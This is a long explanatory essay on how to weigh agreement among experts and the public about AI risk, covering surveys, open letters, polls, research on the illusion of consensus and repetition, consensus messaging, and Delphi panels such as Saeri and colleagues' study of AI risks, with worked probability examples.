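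Portfolio reports that the panel's median expert expects much less progress than the heads of the leading AI companies do. People at these companies have the most obvious reason to exaggerate, but in this case they may have been closer to the truth. That is a reason to take company staff more seriously on benchmarks, where their predictions have been tested, but it doesn't settle whether the systems will be dangerous.

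AI models agree with one another about existential risk far more than human researchers do. *Large language models put existential risk from artificial intelligence at 10%* (2026) reports 241 models' answers to the 2023 AI Impacts question. The mean answer was 10.2%, and the middle 90% of models answered between 3.5% and 15.8%. Among the 1,321 human researchers, the middle 90% of answers ran from 0% to 70%. The models' shared training text probably includes many articles about a 10% risk, so their agreement adds little evidence. The disagreement among humans suggests that they aren't all copying one number, though it also means that most of their answers must be some way from the truth.

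### Open letters

A survey organiser knows how many people received an invitation, but nobody knows how many researchers read an open letter and decided not to sign. Suppose 20,000 researchers see a letter about a danger, and 3% would sign if the danger were real and 2.5% if it weren't. We would expect 600 signatures in the first case and 500 in the second. A letter with 500 names would then be evidence that the danger isn't real, although most readers would take it as evidence that it is.

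People who sign an open letter also agree to wording that someone else wrote. The 2023 statement on extinction is one sentence that puts the risk from AI alongside pandemics and nuclear war as a global priority. It gives no probability, so someone who thinks the risk is 1% can sign it as sincerely as someone who thinks it is 50%. Its signatories included Yoshua Bengio, a pioneer of modern AI, and leaders of AI companies, such as Sam Altman of OpenAI, Daniela Amodei of Anthropic and Lila Ibrahim of Google DeepMind.

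The October 2025 Statement on Superintelligence called for a ban on developing superintelligence until there is broad scientific consensus that it can be done safely, and strong public support. The signatures can't be read as votes on how likely a catastrophe is, because someone who expects one might refuse to sign if they think a ban is unenforceable, and someone who thinks one unlikely might sign because they dislike the concentration of power. The statement also makes scientific consensus a condition for lifting the ban but doesn't specify which scientists to count. The 2026 letter "Pacing the Frontier" likewise concerns what companies should do, and people with the same estimate of the risk can disagree about that.

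Open letters are also prone to information cascades, because readers can see who has already signed. A researcher who admires Hinton or Bengio may sign because one of them did. Since colleagues share many sources, the fiftieth signature from one company adds much less evidence than the first.

Signatories may have other motives, too. A warning about the power of AI can make a company's products sound impressive, and any resulting rules may burden smaller competitors. Mary Phuong of DeepMind told Palisade's interviewers that people should be suspicious of her because an AI laboratory pays her. But employees also have jobs and colleagues to consider before they criticise their industry. Jacob Coxon, the researcher who resigned from Anthropic in September, said that executives and senior researchers express fears in private that they tone down in public.

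These pressures make silence very weak evidence of what somebody believes. Suppose 10% of worried employees would sign a letter and 1% of unworried ones would. A signature has a likelihood ratio of 10 in favour of the person being worried, while not signing has a ratio of 0.90/0.99, or about 0.91. If unworried employees also had something to gain by signing and 5% of them did, the ratio for a signature would drop to 2. Resigning is usually a stronger signal of sincerity than signing, because fewer people would do it for show, but a sincere person can still be wrong.

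An open letter can refute a claim about all experts even if we don't know how many experts didn't sign it. People used to claim that nobody who works in AI worries about extinction, and a list of prominent researchers and company leaders who do is enough to refute that. A short list of distinguished sceptics would likewise refute the claim that every expert is worried.

### What a public majority adds

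From 13 to 15 September 2026, Public First polled 2,064 American adults online for Politico. According to The Blaze's *Poll* (2026), 17% thought AI would almost certainly destroy humanity, 20% saw a significant risk of it and 26% a moderate risk. These groups total 63%, but the largest saw only a moderate risk.

The poll began five days after Coxon's resignation. One post in his thread had 24.1 million views by the time Zeteo reported on it, and the story soon dominated headlines and cable news, so many of the people polled had just heard the warnings of a few researchers at a few companies. Suppose the probability that a majority would express concern after such a week were 95% if the danger was real and 90% if it wasn't. Finding a majority would then have a likelihood ratio of about 1.06, enough to raise the probability that the danger is real from 20% to 21%. Polling ten times as many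 people would measure public opinion more precisely but would not change that ratio.

The September news can't be the whole explanation, though. SmarterArticles' *Most Americans Fear AI Extinction* (2026) describes an October 2025 YouGov survey for Yahoo News, in which 53% of 1,770 adults thought it somewhat or very likely that AI would destroy humanity. The two polls used different questions, so the ten-point difference between them doesn't reliably measure how much opinion changed.

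The public's views on AI differ from the experts'. In a 2025 survey by the Pew Research Center, 56% of AI experts but only 17% of American adults expected AI to have a positive effect on the United States over the next twenty years. The public also expected less progress than the experts did in 71% of the forecasts that the Forecasting Research Institute compared. For example, experts expected generative AI to assist with 18% of American working hours by 2030, while the public's median forecast was 10%. People who expect slower progress and a worse outcome must be drawing on something besides expert opinion, perhaps films, their experience of social media or distrust of technology companies. These sources make the public more independent of AI researchers, but they provide little evidence about whether a future system will escape human control.

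The public knows some things about AI first-hand. Chatbot users are the right people to ask whether chatbots are helpful, and 85% of those in the YouGov survey found them at least somewhat helpful. The public should also be asked what level of risk is acceptable, since they would bear it. In the Politico poll, 48% wanted to pause AI development and 31% wanted it to continue. A democratic government has reason to consider that result even if most respondents have no special knowledge of AI.

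The wording affects the size of the majority here too. NDTV cites an AI Policy Institute survey in which 83% of Americans favoured regulating AI or slowing its development. Someone who wants safety tests but no delay would count towards that 83%, but probably not towards the 48% who want a pause.

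## How people respond to agreement and repetition

In the days before the Politico poll of September 2026, news outlets repeated the warnings of a few AI researchers many times. In psychology experiments, many people who read several reports like these count the reports rather than the original sources, even when they can name those sources.

### Four articles that quote one expert

Yousif, Aboody and Keil (2019), in *The Illusion of Consensus*, gave American adults invented news articles about whether Japan's economy would keep improving. One group read four optimistic articles, each citing a different expert, and one pessimistic article. A second group read the same articles, but all four optimistic ones cited the same expert. A third group read only one optimistic and one pessimistic article. The 80 people in each group rated from 0 to 100 how much they agreed that the economy would keep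 improving.

The second and third groups had both heard from one expert on each side, but the second group's average rating was 13 points higher. It was only 2 points lower than the average for the group that heard from four optimistic experts. This is the illusion of consensus, the tendency to give many reports of one source as much weight as reports of many sources.

The researchers ran five experiments like this, each with 240 new participants. The table shows how many points each kind of agreement added to the average rating, compared with reading one article on each side.

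| What participants read | Four supportive sources | One supportive source, cited four times |
|---|---|---|
| News articles on Japan's economy | +15 | +13 |
| Student essays on a Swedish tax policy | +12 | +11 |
| The Japan articles, with a question about the sources before the rating | +14 | +11 |
| The Japan articles, counting only people who had said that separate sources are more believable | +20 | +14 |
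| News articles about a bear at a school | +23 | +4 |

Most participants could pick out the sources they had read from a longer list, and excluding those who couldn't made the illusion slightly stronger, so it wasn't simply a result of overlooking the names. Participants also had little reason to think the students writing about Swedish tax had checked anything, since the instructions said the students had to cite sources and every supportive essay contained the same six facts.

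In the fourth experiment, participants first said whether they would find articles more believable if each cited its own source or if all cited the same one. Half chose separate sources, a third saw no difference, and 16% chose the shared source. Even among those who chose separate sources, one source cited four times added 14 points.

These results don't prove that people ignore shared sources altogether. In each of the first three experiments, separate sources added 1 to 3 points more than a single source did. Those differences could be chance, but together the three experiments are compatible with a real difference of up to about 5 points. The fourth experiment found a 6-point difference, but it had too few participants to tell whether the difference was real.

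### When people do tell one source from several

The bear stories gave a very different result. Confidence rose by 23 points when several students said they had seen a bear, but by only 4 points when one such student was cited four times. Yousif and colleagues suggest that the illusion is strongest for claims that are hard to know directly, such as an economist's conclusions from data, and weaker for something anyone at the school could have seen, such as a bear.

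Another explanation, proposed by Saoirse Connor Desai, Belinda Xie and Brett Hayes in 2022, is that readers may doubt whether the economists were independent in the first place. Economists who forecast Japan's growth probably all use the same official statistics, so four of them may not seem much better than one. The three researchers therefore tested sources whose independence was easier to see. According to *Source independence affects argument persuasiveness when the relevance is clear* (Alister, Ransom and Perfors, 2022), participants read Twitter-style posts about an invented election, four predicting that one candidate would win and one disagreeing. Participants found the four posts more convincing when they cited four different polling companies than when they all cited the same one.

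Open Forum's *Breaking the “illusion of consensus”* quotes Connor Desai as saying that the illusion also shrinks when people learn how the original sources used evidence to reach their conclusions.

Doubts about independence may explain why four economists counted for little more than one, but not why one economist cited four times added 13 points. Some of Connor Desai's participants explained in their own words that an expert whom everyone cites is probably especially credible. Coady made the same argument about followers who choose their leaders well.

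Suppose that one of two experts, an optimist and a pessimist, is right, and that each of five journalists independently picks the right one to quote 60% of the time. If four quote the optimist and one quotes the pessimist, a reader who started at 50% has good reason to become more confident in the optimist, because the odds that the optimist is right are now 1.5⁴ ÷ 1.5, or about 3.4 to 1, which is a probability of 77%. If instead four independent experts disagreed with a fifth, and each was right 70% of the time, the probability that the four were right would be 93%. The journalists' agreement would be equally strong evidence only if they also chose correctly 70% of the time.

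Alister and colleagues think people also want to know whether the sources influenced those who endorse a claim. In each of three experiments, just over 100 people rated 12 claims (for example, that narcissists are more politically engaged) before and after reading four posts about each. In the first experiment, four users each shared either a different news item based on separate evidence or the same item. Participants moved towards the posts' view by similar amounts in both cases. The second experiment gave almost identical results, even though one user wrote all four posts.

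In the third experiment, the users said they had formed their opinion after reading the study they were sharing. Separate studies now persuaded people more than a single study when the posts supported a claim, but less when the posts opposed one, which nobody had predicted. Alister and colleagues conclude that people take independence into account once they can see that the sources shaped the endorsers' views. The evidence for this is thin, because a statistical model that included independence predicted the ratings only marginally better than one that left it out.

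They also argue that ignoring independence can be sensible on social media, where people often share articles they haven't read to support opinions they already hold. This habit is a good reason to give the users' opinions less weight. But four university studies that reach the same conclusion are still stronger evidence than one, even if the people sharing them haven't read them, as long as nobody picked the four from a larger set with mixed results.

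The averages also don't show how much people differ. *How Convincing Is a Crowd?*, a later paper by Alister and others, found that only 23% of participants consistently preferred agreement based on separate sources. *Sensitivity to Online Consensus Effects Within Individuals and Claim Types*, which tested 60 claims, found that about a third of participants were sensitive to whether sources were independent. A quarter of that third were more persuaded by shared sources, and the effect on them was as strong as the opposite effect on the rest. If each sensitive person's rating shifted by 12 points in one direction or the other, the opposite shifts would partly cancel, and the average difference for the whole group would be only 2 points. That is about what Yousif and colleagues found in their first three experiments.

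The number of repetitions matters too. In *Limits of repetition in the illusion of consensus* (2025), Connor Desai, Ransom and colleagues showed people posts by invented news outlets about genetically modified crops. Everyone read one post on each side, then nine more in favour of the crops, in three batches of three. For 65 people, every post cited a different expert. For another 67, the supportive posts all cited the same one. Confidence rose in both groups after the first batch. It then kept rising in the group that read new experts, but levelled off in the other. A second experiment, with 146 people and posts against the crops, produced the same pattern.

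Yousif's participants read only four supportive articles, so they may have stopped before the repetition became obvious. But levelling off only partly corrects for repetition, because the first three repeats raised people's confidence and it stayed higher even after they had seen the same name ten times. The researchers also excluded participants who clearly misremembered the experts, so less attentive readers may correct for repetition even less.

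People do better when someone tells them outright about the dependence. Alister and colleagues cite a 1987 study by Stephen Harkins and Richard Petty, in which participants learned that several people who agreed had all sat on the same committee. The participants then gave the group no more weight than a single person.

### Seeing the dependence but not adjusting for it

Even people who know about a dependence may not know what to do about it. In *Reasoning about (In)Dependent Evidence*, Strittmatter, Pilditch and Lagnado (2024) gave 80 people a medical case and a criminal case. In the medical case, a patient had a 10% chance of having a malignant tumour before two doctors each reported that she had one. One doctor was a novice who was right 80% of the time, and the other was a senior who was right 95% of the time. The second doctor had either read the first doctor's report before examining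 the patient or knew nothing about it. The criminal case had the same structure, with two forensic investigators.

If the doctors work independently, the odds of a tumour are 1/9 × 4 × 19, or about 8.4 to 1, a probability of 89%. Across both cases, participants' average estimate was 87% when the reports were independent, very close to the right answer. When the second investigator had read the first one's report, their average estimate was 84%, a difference small enough to be due to chance.

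How far the estimate should have dropped depends on how much the second investigator relied on the first. Suppose the senior doctor reports first, and the novice copies her half the time and judges for himself otherwise. If there is a tumour and she has said so, the novice agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.8, or 90%. If there is no tumour and she has wrongly reported one, the novice agrees with probability 0.5 + 0.5 × 0.2, or 60%. His agreement therefore has a likelihood ratio of 1.5 instead of 4, and the probability of a tumour is 76%.

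Participants noticed when the second report depended on the first. On a scale from 0 to 100, they rated its dependence at 46 when the second investigator had read the first report and 11 when he hadn't. They also realised that a novice would rely on a senior more than the reverse. People who saw a stronger dependence raised their estimates less after the second report, but perceived dependence explained only about 4% of the variation.

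The investigators' different levels of skill may have distracted participants from the dependence between their reports. The 2024 study by Strittmatter and colleagues built on a 2020 study by Pilditch and others, in which two investigators looked into a plane crash. When the investigators in the 2020 study were equally reliable, participants saw that independent reports were better evidence. When one was more reliable, participants allowed for the reliability but mostly neglected the dependence. The 2024 study had no cases with equally reliable investigators, so it can't confirm that the difference in skill distracted participants.

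People make similar mistakes when they are paid to be accurate. Economists use the term "correlation neglect" for the failure to allow for shared information. Benjamin Enke and Florian Zimmermann (2019) tested it by asking people to estimate an unknown number from computers' noisy estimates. One group saw the computers' estimates directly. The other group saw the first computer's estimate and several reports, each of which averaged that estimate with one from another computer. Both groups had the same information, but the second had to undo the averaging to recover the original estimates.

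For example, suppose four computers' estimates are 100, 40, 60 and 40, so the best estimate is their average, 60. A person in the second group sees 100, 70, 80 and 70, which average 80, because each of the last three reports is halfway between that computer's own estimate and the first computer's 100. To correct this, the person has to double each of those three reports and subtract 100, which recovers the original 40, 60 and 40.

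Many participants gave the repeated estimate too much weight, while others corrected for it well. Enke and Zimmermann found that most people could do the arithmetic but approached the problem wrongly. Drawing their attention to the original estimates improved their answers considerably. People seem to struggle mainly to recognise which correction the problem needs, which would also explain why Strittmatter's participants could describe a dependence but barely adjusted their estimates for it.

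### Why familiar statements seem truer

Repetition can make a statement more convincing even when nobody cites a source. In 1977 Lynn Hasher, David Goldstein and Thomas Toppino asked students to rate how likely plausible statements were to be true, in three sessions two weeks apart. Some statements appeared in every session. The students rated these as more likely to be true in later sessions, whether they were true or false, while their ratings of new statements hardly changed. Psychologists call this the illusory truth effect.

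According to the leading explanation, people find a statement easier to process the second time and take that ease as a sign of truth. This habit may be reasonable, since people encounter many true statements more than once. Pillai and Fazio, in *Repeated by Many Versus Repeated by One*, distinguish two kinds of ease. Seeing the same words again makes them easier to read, and encountering the same idea again makes its meaning easier to grasp. If ease of grasping the meaning matters more, a paraphrase should make a statement seem true about as well as an exact repeat does.

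Pillai and Fazio cite earlier research in which repeating a claim raised its truth rating by an average of about half a standard deviation. In their own three experiments, repetition raised ratings by 0.13 to 0.20 points on a six-point scale. New headlines scored about 3.65 and repeated ones about 3.8, both between "possibly false" and "possibly true". Repetition made people slightly less doubtful about headlines they couldn't judge, but it didn't convince them.

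Repeating a claim increases people's belief in it by less and less. Connor Desai and colleagues describe a study in which people encountered trivia statements up to 16 times over two weeks. Their belief in the statements rose noticeably at first but changed little after the first five to ten exposures. Other studies have found that very frequent repetition can backfire, perhaps because people suspect someone is trying to persuade them.

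### One person repeating, or several people agreeing

Pillai and Fazio tested whether repetition has a stronger effect when it comes from several people. In their first experiment, 262 participants read true news headlines, some three times in the same words and others in three versions from different outlets. When they later rated the headlines, exact repeats scored 3.84 and paraphrased headlines 3.81, compared with 3.64 for new headlines. In the second experiment, with 229 participants, each headline appeared beside a photograph of the person who had shared it. Headlines shared three times by one person later scored 3.81, and those shared once by each of three people scored 3.79.

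Three people who share identical words may all have copied them, so the 227 participants in the third experiment saw either one person repeating the same words or three people each sharing their own version. The scores were 3.81 for one person and 3.82 for three.

Participants had trouble remembering who shared what, since they read 72 headlines in random order. In the second experiment, they estimated on average that 1.9 people had shared a headline when one person had, and 2.1 when three had. Even the 62 participants who best distinguished the two kinds of headline gave both nearly the same truth rating, but their memories were also far from perfect. Yousif's participants, by contrast, read five articles on one question and mostly knew who had cited whom. So people may count one source several times because they forget it was the same source, or because they remember but don't adjust for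 it.

The results also mean that people give genuine agreement too little weight. Three people who had each checked a story would be better evidence than one person repeating it, but participants believed the story about equally in either case.

Repetition can also make an opinion seem more popular. In six experiments, Kimberlee Weaver and colleagues (2007) asked people to judge how common an opinion was within a group. When one member expressed an opinion several times, participants thought more of the group shared it, even if they knew the same person had spoken each time. Weaver and colleagues found that this happened because the opinion came to mind more easily, rather than because participants consciously concluded that a repeated opinion must be widespread.

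### Conforming in public and changing one's mind

People may agree with a majority because it has convinced them, or because they don't want to stand out. In the 1950s Solomon Asch asked students to say aloud which of three lines was as long as a fourth. Each student was in a group where all the others were working for Asch, and in 12 of the 18 rounds the others all gave the same wrong answer. The students went along with them about a third of the time, although people who answered alone almost never made mistakes. About a quarter of the students never gave in.

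In later interviews, some students who had given in said they had started to doubt their eyesight. Others said they had known the majority was wrong but hadn't wanted to seem different. Students conformed much less often when they could write their answers down privately, so most of the conformity was probably students going along in public without changing their minds. Someone who heard only the spoken answers couldn't tell which students had changed their minds.

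Axel Franzen and Sebastian Mader (2023) repeated the experiment in Switzerland and found that people gave the majority's wrong answer 33% of the time. Paying participants for correct answers gave them a reason to say what they saw, and the rate dropped to 25%. Either the majority had persuaded the people who still answered wrongly, or the payment didn't make up for the embarrassment of disagreeing.

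The psychologist Robert Cialdini coined the term "social proof" for treating other people's actions or beliefs as a guide to what is correct. Asch's students were relying on social proof only if the majority made them doubt their eyes. The term fits the online experiments better, because the participants answered anonymously and had no group to please. Some may have tried to give the answer they thought the researchers wanted, but that wouldn't explain why people discounted the repeated bear sighting but not the repeated economic forecast.

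### When it makes sense to follow the majority

Following a majority is often right, even for someone whose own evidence points the other way. Suppose a claim is as likely to be true as false, and five people each have a piece of evidence that is right 70% of the time. One person's evidence is against the claim, but she learns that the other four accept it. If those four judged independently, the odds are (7/3)⁴ × 3/7, or about 12.7 to 1, in favour of the claim. She should then think the claim 93% likely, compared with 30% on her own evidence alone.

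If she knows that three of the four copied the other one, she has only one piece of evidence on each side, and the probability is 50%. Usually she won't know. If there is a 50% chance that they copied, the combined likelihood ratio is

[0.5 × 0.7⁴ + 0.5 × 0.7] ÷ [0.5 × 0.3⁴ + 0.5 × 0.3] ≈ 3.05

Her own contrary evidence lowers the odds to about 1.3 to 1, a probability of 57%. This is much closer to 50% than to 93% because unanimity is a sign of copying, as it was with the ten experts who might have copied one another. She should still bet on the majority's answer. Overlooking dependence would lead her to the same choice but make her much too sure of it.

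Checking sources also takes time, and few readers of five articles about Japan's economy would gain much from spending an hour tracing the articles' sources. For small decisions, treating agreement as a sign of truth is a sensible shortcut. People seem to adjust this shortcut to the subject, since agreement persuaded participants in the study of 60 claims more when a claim was likely to have a factual answer.

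People also sometimes trust others too little. In experiments on advice, people who see someone else's estimate typically move less than halfway towards it, even when the adviser is as good as they are and averaging the two estimates would be more accurate. Someone who gives other people's views too little weight in general, and repeated sources too much, may end up near the right answer by luck. But the two errors won't reliably cancel, because a source can be repeated any number of times.

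Following the majority can also start a cascade, which can leave the group less accurate even though each follower gains.

### Telling people what climate scientists agree on

If people treat agreement as evidence, telling them about real agreement should change their beliefs. Researchers have tested this most often with climate change, usually by telling people that 97% of climate scientists agree that humans are causing it. Many people who haven't heard this figure guess a much lower one.

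Messages about scientific agreement change what people think scientists believe more than they change what people believe themselves. Across 43 experiments on climate change, vaccination and genetically modified food, a single message raised people's estimates of scientific agreement by 0.55 standard deviations, but their belief in the scientific facts by only 0.12. If one person who saw the message and one who didn't were picked at random, the first would give the higher estimate of agreement about 65% of the time and have the stronger belief about 53% of the time. With no effect, both figures would be 50%.

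*A 27-country test of communicating the scientific consensus on climate change* found that telling people about the consensus shifted their beliefs by 0.06 to 0.10 standard deviations. Worry rose by about 0.05, which could have been chance, and support for public action did not directly increase. The messages worked better on people who were less familiar with them or had underestimated the agreement, including people on the political right and those who distrusted climate scientists. Adding that scientists agree climate change is a crisis made no further difference. According to Cosmos, this may be because participants already thought most scientists held that view. The researchers recruited through social media, so their participants were younger, better educated and more politically engaged than average.

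Many researchers who run such experiments use the gateway belief model, in which learning about scientific agreement changes people's beliefs and worry, which in turn change their support for action. *The Gateway Belief Model* reports an experiment with 6,301 Americans in which a message about the consensus increased belief in climate change and worry about it. People with greater belief and worry supported action more. The evidence for this last step is weaker because the experimenters controlled who saw the message but not who worried, and people who already favour climate policies may worry more for other reasons. Critics have also disputed the statistical methods behind the model.

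A simpler worry is that participants just repeat the number from memory when asked how many scientists agree. *Beyond Memory and Experimenter Demand* tested this by assuming that everyone who answered at or near 97% after the message did so from memory or to please the researchers. Even under that assumption, the message corrected some misperceptions. People who answered exactly 97% also said they found the message more persuasive than the rest did, and they changed their own beliefs slightly more. One would expect the opposite if they were only repeating the number.

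A message about agreement may also improve people's opinion of the scientists. In *Learning from and about scientists*, a survey experiment with 2,545 people, the improved opinion accounted for up to about 40% of the message's effect on belief in human-caused climate change. The scientists' perceived skill mattered most. Readers may reason, as in Bovens and Hartmann's model, that scientists who were guessing would not all reach the same answer.

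*New evidence for the Gateway (mis)Belief Model* (Dolan, 2025) describes a study in which brief exposure to climate misinformation lowered people's estimates of scientific agreement. People who gave lower estimates also tended to have weaker belief in human-caused climate change and to support action less.

People can't tell from the 97% figure how many separate kinds of evidence climate scientists have. They have many, including temperature records, satellite measurements and the physics of greenhouse gases.

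### Messages about what AI experts think

Much less research has tested such messages about AI. *How Scientific Consensus Messaging Promotes Public Support for Socially Good AI* (2026) reports two experiments with messages about scientific agreement on AI that benefits society. The messages led people to think that scientists agreed more. This perception was linked to more favourable beliefs and more hope, which were in turn linked to greater support for AI research. The effect through beliefs was stronger among people who doubted that scientists could work together effectively, while the effect through hope was stronger among people who thought scientists could. These effects are indirect, so they can occur even when a message barely changes overall support.

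The messages were about the benefits of AI, so the results can't show how people would respond to hearing that most researchers see a serious risk of extinction. The effect might be larger or smaller than with climate change, or even be in the opposite direction.

Forecasts about AI had little effect on people's views in a survey experiment described in UC Merced's *Future Shock or Future Shrug* (2025). The political scientists Anil Menon and Baobao Zhang gave 2,440 American adults different timelines for AI development, with predicted arrival dates for "transformative AI" ranging from 2026 to 2060. According to UC Merced's *People Don't Worry About Losing Jobs to AI*, shorter timelines made people slightly more anxious about losing their own jobs, but did not meaningfully change their views about when job losses would happen or their support for retraining workers or a universal basic income.

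Menon and Zhang's experiment doesn't measure the effect of agreement, because they varied the date but not the number of experts who agreed on it. They also ran it when far fewer people had used AI at work (March 2024, according to *Yawning to Unemployment, Warnings About AI Taking Jobs Fall on Deaf Ears*).

The reasons experts give may change more minds than the dates they predict. In a study described by King's College London, taking orders from an algorithm affected workers' satisfaction and performance but not their views on using AI in public policy. Reading expert commentary on AI's possible effects on society did change their opinions, and the change was still there days later, even when the commentary contradicted their earlier beliefs. The study did not compare one expert with several, and the change could have come from the information in the commentary, the experts' authority or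 both.

People who attended the Harvard event on extinction risk also heard arguments and a discussion. *Views on AI Existential Risk Before and After a Public Event* reports that the 89 who answered both surveys had a median estimate of 70% afterwards, higher than the audience's median before the event. The organisers had no comparison group that heard only how many experts were worried, so nobody can tell how much of the increase came from the arguments and how much from being among people who took them seriously.

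## Methods for pooling the opinions of experts who share information

People who hear that experts agree rarely allow enough for the sources those experts share. Panel organisers are better placed to do so because they choose the experts, decide what the experts see of one another's answers, and combine the results.

### The Delphi method, round by round

The Delphi method, which Norman Dalkey and Olaf Helmer described in 1963, is a survey in rounds. In the first round, each expert answers alone. The organisers then send everyone an anonymous summary of the answers and reasons, and each expert answers again, with the option to revise. After one or two more rounds, the organisers publish the final answers.

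Anonymity removes some of the pressure that made Asch's students agree with a majority they could see was wrong. A junior researcher can contradict a Nobel laureate without knowing it, and an expert who changes her mind doesn't lose face. The rounds can also clear up misunderstandings, since an expert who misread a definition can notice the mistake and correct her answer.

The method does not correct for shared sources. If all the panellists formed their views from METR's chart, they can repeat any error in the chart even though they answer alone in the first round. Anonymity can even hide dependence, because comments from two people who share an office look like independent opinions.

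Feedback between rounds also adds dependence, because experts who see the panel's average tend to move towards it. Da and Huang, in *Harnessing the wisdom of crowds*, found a similar effect on Estimize, a website where users forecast company earnings. The more public information users viewed before making a forecast, the less weight they put on their private information. Their individual forecasts became more accurate, but the consensus became less accurate because it contained less private information. Organisers of a Delphi study can guard against this by keeping the first-round answers, which the experts gave before seeing anyone else's.

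Seeing other experts' reasons helps more than seeing their estimates. In an earlier example, three experts estimated that an AI system could complete 40%, 50% and 60% of a set of tasks. All three had used a published test that found 40%, and two had also each run their own test, with results of 60% and 80%. If the organisers circulate only the estimates, the experts may all settle on 50% without learning what the private tests found. If the two experts describe their tests, everyone can average the three results and agree on 60%.

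### A Delphi panel of 272 AI experts

Saeri and colleagues, whose core team works at MIT and the University of Queensland, used the Delphi method to compare AI risks. Experts needed at least two years in a relevant job or three substantial contributions to research on AI governance and risk. The team sent 826 invitations to people in its own database and to colleagues whom participants nominated, and received 163 completed surveys. The remaining experts, about 109, nominated themselves on a public form or came through professional networks.

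This kind of recruitment favours people who already share sources, and Saeri and colleagues acknowledge that volunteers for a survey on AI risk may be more worried than other experts. The panel's members came from 37 countries, but 79% were from Europe or North America, and only nine said they worked at a frontier AI company.

All the experts used the same list of 24 risks, which an earlier project had condensed from 1,725 risks in 74 published frameworks. They rated only the risks they said they knew about, so the number of raters ranged from 34 for environmental harm to 163 for a lack of transparency. For each risk, an expert divided 100 percentage points among five levels of harm over the next five years. The top level, catastrophic, covered outcomes such as more than a million deaths, losses of at least $100 billion or the global collapse of democracy.

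When experts all rate the same list of risks, those who give similar numbers have at least answered the same question. But any flaw in the wording affects the whole panel. Some experts may have been thinking of deaths and others of financial losses. The team also raised the financial threshold from $10 billion to $100 billion after testing the survey on six people. Some risks on the list overlap. An AI system that helps someone make a biological weapon could count under both "dangerous capabilities" and "weapons and cyberattacks", so high ratings for both may partly reflect the same worry.

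The experts gave their first ratings in September 2025. In October they saw histograms of the panel's ratings, anonymous comments and summaries of those comments, and could change their answers. They repeated this in November with October's results. Of the 272 experts, 214 completed all three rounds. The survey filled in each expert's previous answers automatically, which may have discouraged changes. An AI model wrote at least some of the summaries, so a mistake in one could have influenced many experts, although they could also read the original comments.

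Saeri and colleagues report the final ratings but not how much they changed between rounds, so readers can't tell how much of the agreement existed before the experts saw one another's answers. In their comments, some panellists disagreed with the other experts' answers. One thought other experts were overlooking how often users deliberately prompt AI systems to produce toxic content. Another was surprised that so few people saw a high risk of toxic content in the arts and recreation sector.

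The table shows the five risks with the highest average severity.

| Risk | Experts who said they knew the subject | Chance of catastrophe by 2030 without new measures [95% interval] | Chance with "pragmatic" measures |
|---|---|---|---|
| AI with dangerous capabilities | 120 | 21.5% [16.9, 26.4] | 12% |
| Weapons and cyberattacks | 84 | 21.0% [15.1, 27.5] | 12% |
| Concentration of power | 80 | 18.0% [12.1, 24.8] | 11% |
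| Competition between developers or states | 68 | 16.6% [12.0, 21.6] | 7% |
| False information | 71 | 12.8% [8.9, 18.1] | 5 to 10% |

The last column is harder to interpret than the one before it. Saeri and colleagues described the measures only as pragmatic and cost-effective, so different experts may have imagined different policies.

MIT's *Prioritizing the risks from Artificial Intelligence*, a web page about the study, reports that 18 of the 24 risks have at least a 10% chance of causing a catastrophe. If each of the 18 had a 10% chance, the chance of at least one catastrophe would be about 85% if the risks were independent, but 10% if they would all happen together or not at all. Saeri and colleagues didn't ask about this combined chance, and they warn that the outcomes are probably correlated.

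The experts also rated, from 1 to 5, how vulnerable different groups were to each risk. A rating counted as a consensus if at least 90% of answers were within one point of the median and enough experts chose the median itself (more than 60% according to the main text, more than 50% according to the supplement). By this standard, the experts reached a consensus on 81% of the ratings with a median of 5 ("extremely vulnerable") but only 14% of those with a median of 3 ("moderately vulnerable"). The difference is partly arithmetic, because 5 is the top of the scale and can be the median only if at least half the answers are 5, whereas the median can be 3 even if few experts chose it.

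### What the interval leaves out

The interval of 16.9% to 26.4% for dangerous capabilities estimates how much the average would vary if the team repeated the study with other experts of the same kind. The team calculated it by bootstrapping. If all 120 experts answered, a computer draws 120 of their answers at random, allowing repeats, and averages them. It does this thousands of times, and the middle 95% of the averages form the interval.

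The interval's width depends on how much the experts differ and how many of them there are. With 120 experts, an interval this wide implies that their individual answers had a standard deviation of about 27 percentage points, so they disagreed a great deal about the risk.

An error that every expert shares doesn't make the interval wider. Suppose a mistaken assumption had raised all the answers by 10 points. Without it, the average would have been 11.5% and the interval 6.9% to 16.4%, which is the same width as before. With four times as many experts making the same assumption, the interval would have been about half as wide, but the average would still have been 10 points too high.

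The effective-number formula shows roughly how much wider the interval should be. If the experts' errors had a correlation of 0.05, the 120 experts would count as about 17 independent ones, and the adjusted interval would run from about 9% to 34%. With a correlation of 0.2, it would run from zero to almost 50%.

### A report that experts write together

The International AI Safety Report 2026 combines experts' views without a vote. Yoshua Bengio chaired it, and more than 100 experts contributed. More than 30 countries and international organisations, including the European Union and the United Nations, nominated advisers to comment on drafts, but the writers decided the final content. Governments therefore had less control over the report than over the United Nations climate panel's summaries for policymakers, which they approve line by line.

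The writers describe disagreement in words instead of percentages. For example, they report that experts disagree about how likely people are to lose control of AI systems, but they don't count how many experts hold each view.

People who agree on a text can disagree widely about the risk, as with the signatories of the 2023 statement on extinction. If five writers put the chance of a disaster at 1%, 5%, 10%, 30% and 50%, a survey would report the median of 10% and the range, but a joint report might say only that "the risk is not negligible".

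Joint writing also has advantages over surveys. The writers of a scientific review have to cite evidence, and colleagues who disagree can point out its flaws, whereas survey respondents can give a number without any reason. If both optimists and pessimists tried to weaken a sentence and failed, that is some evidence that the sentence is right. Readers can also use the citations to trace a claim to its primary source, which they can't do with a percentage from a survey.

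The report and the Delphi study are not fully separate sources. The study, by Saeri and colleagues, cites the report at the start of its introduction, and at least one researcher, Stephen Casper, contributed to both. When the two agree on a risk, readers need to check whether the panellists had read the same evidence that the report uses.

### Weighting experts by their test results

Some experts are more accurate than others, so it seems sensible to give the more accurate ones more weight. Roger Cooke, who with Kallen tested whether experts on 28 panels were independent, developed a well-known way to do this. Each expert answers both the questions of interest and test questions whose answers the organisers know. For each question, the expert gives a middle estimate and a range that should contain the true value 90% of the time.

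If an expert gives accurate 90% ranges for 20 test questions, the true value should fall outside them about twice. An expert whose ranges miss eight times is almost certainly overconfident, because someone with accurate ranges would miss at least that often only about once in 2,400 tests. Cooke uses a probability of this kind as an accuracy score and multiplies it by a score for how narrow the ranges are to get the expert's weight. Experts whose accuracy score falls below a cut-off get no weight.

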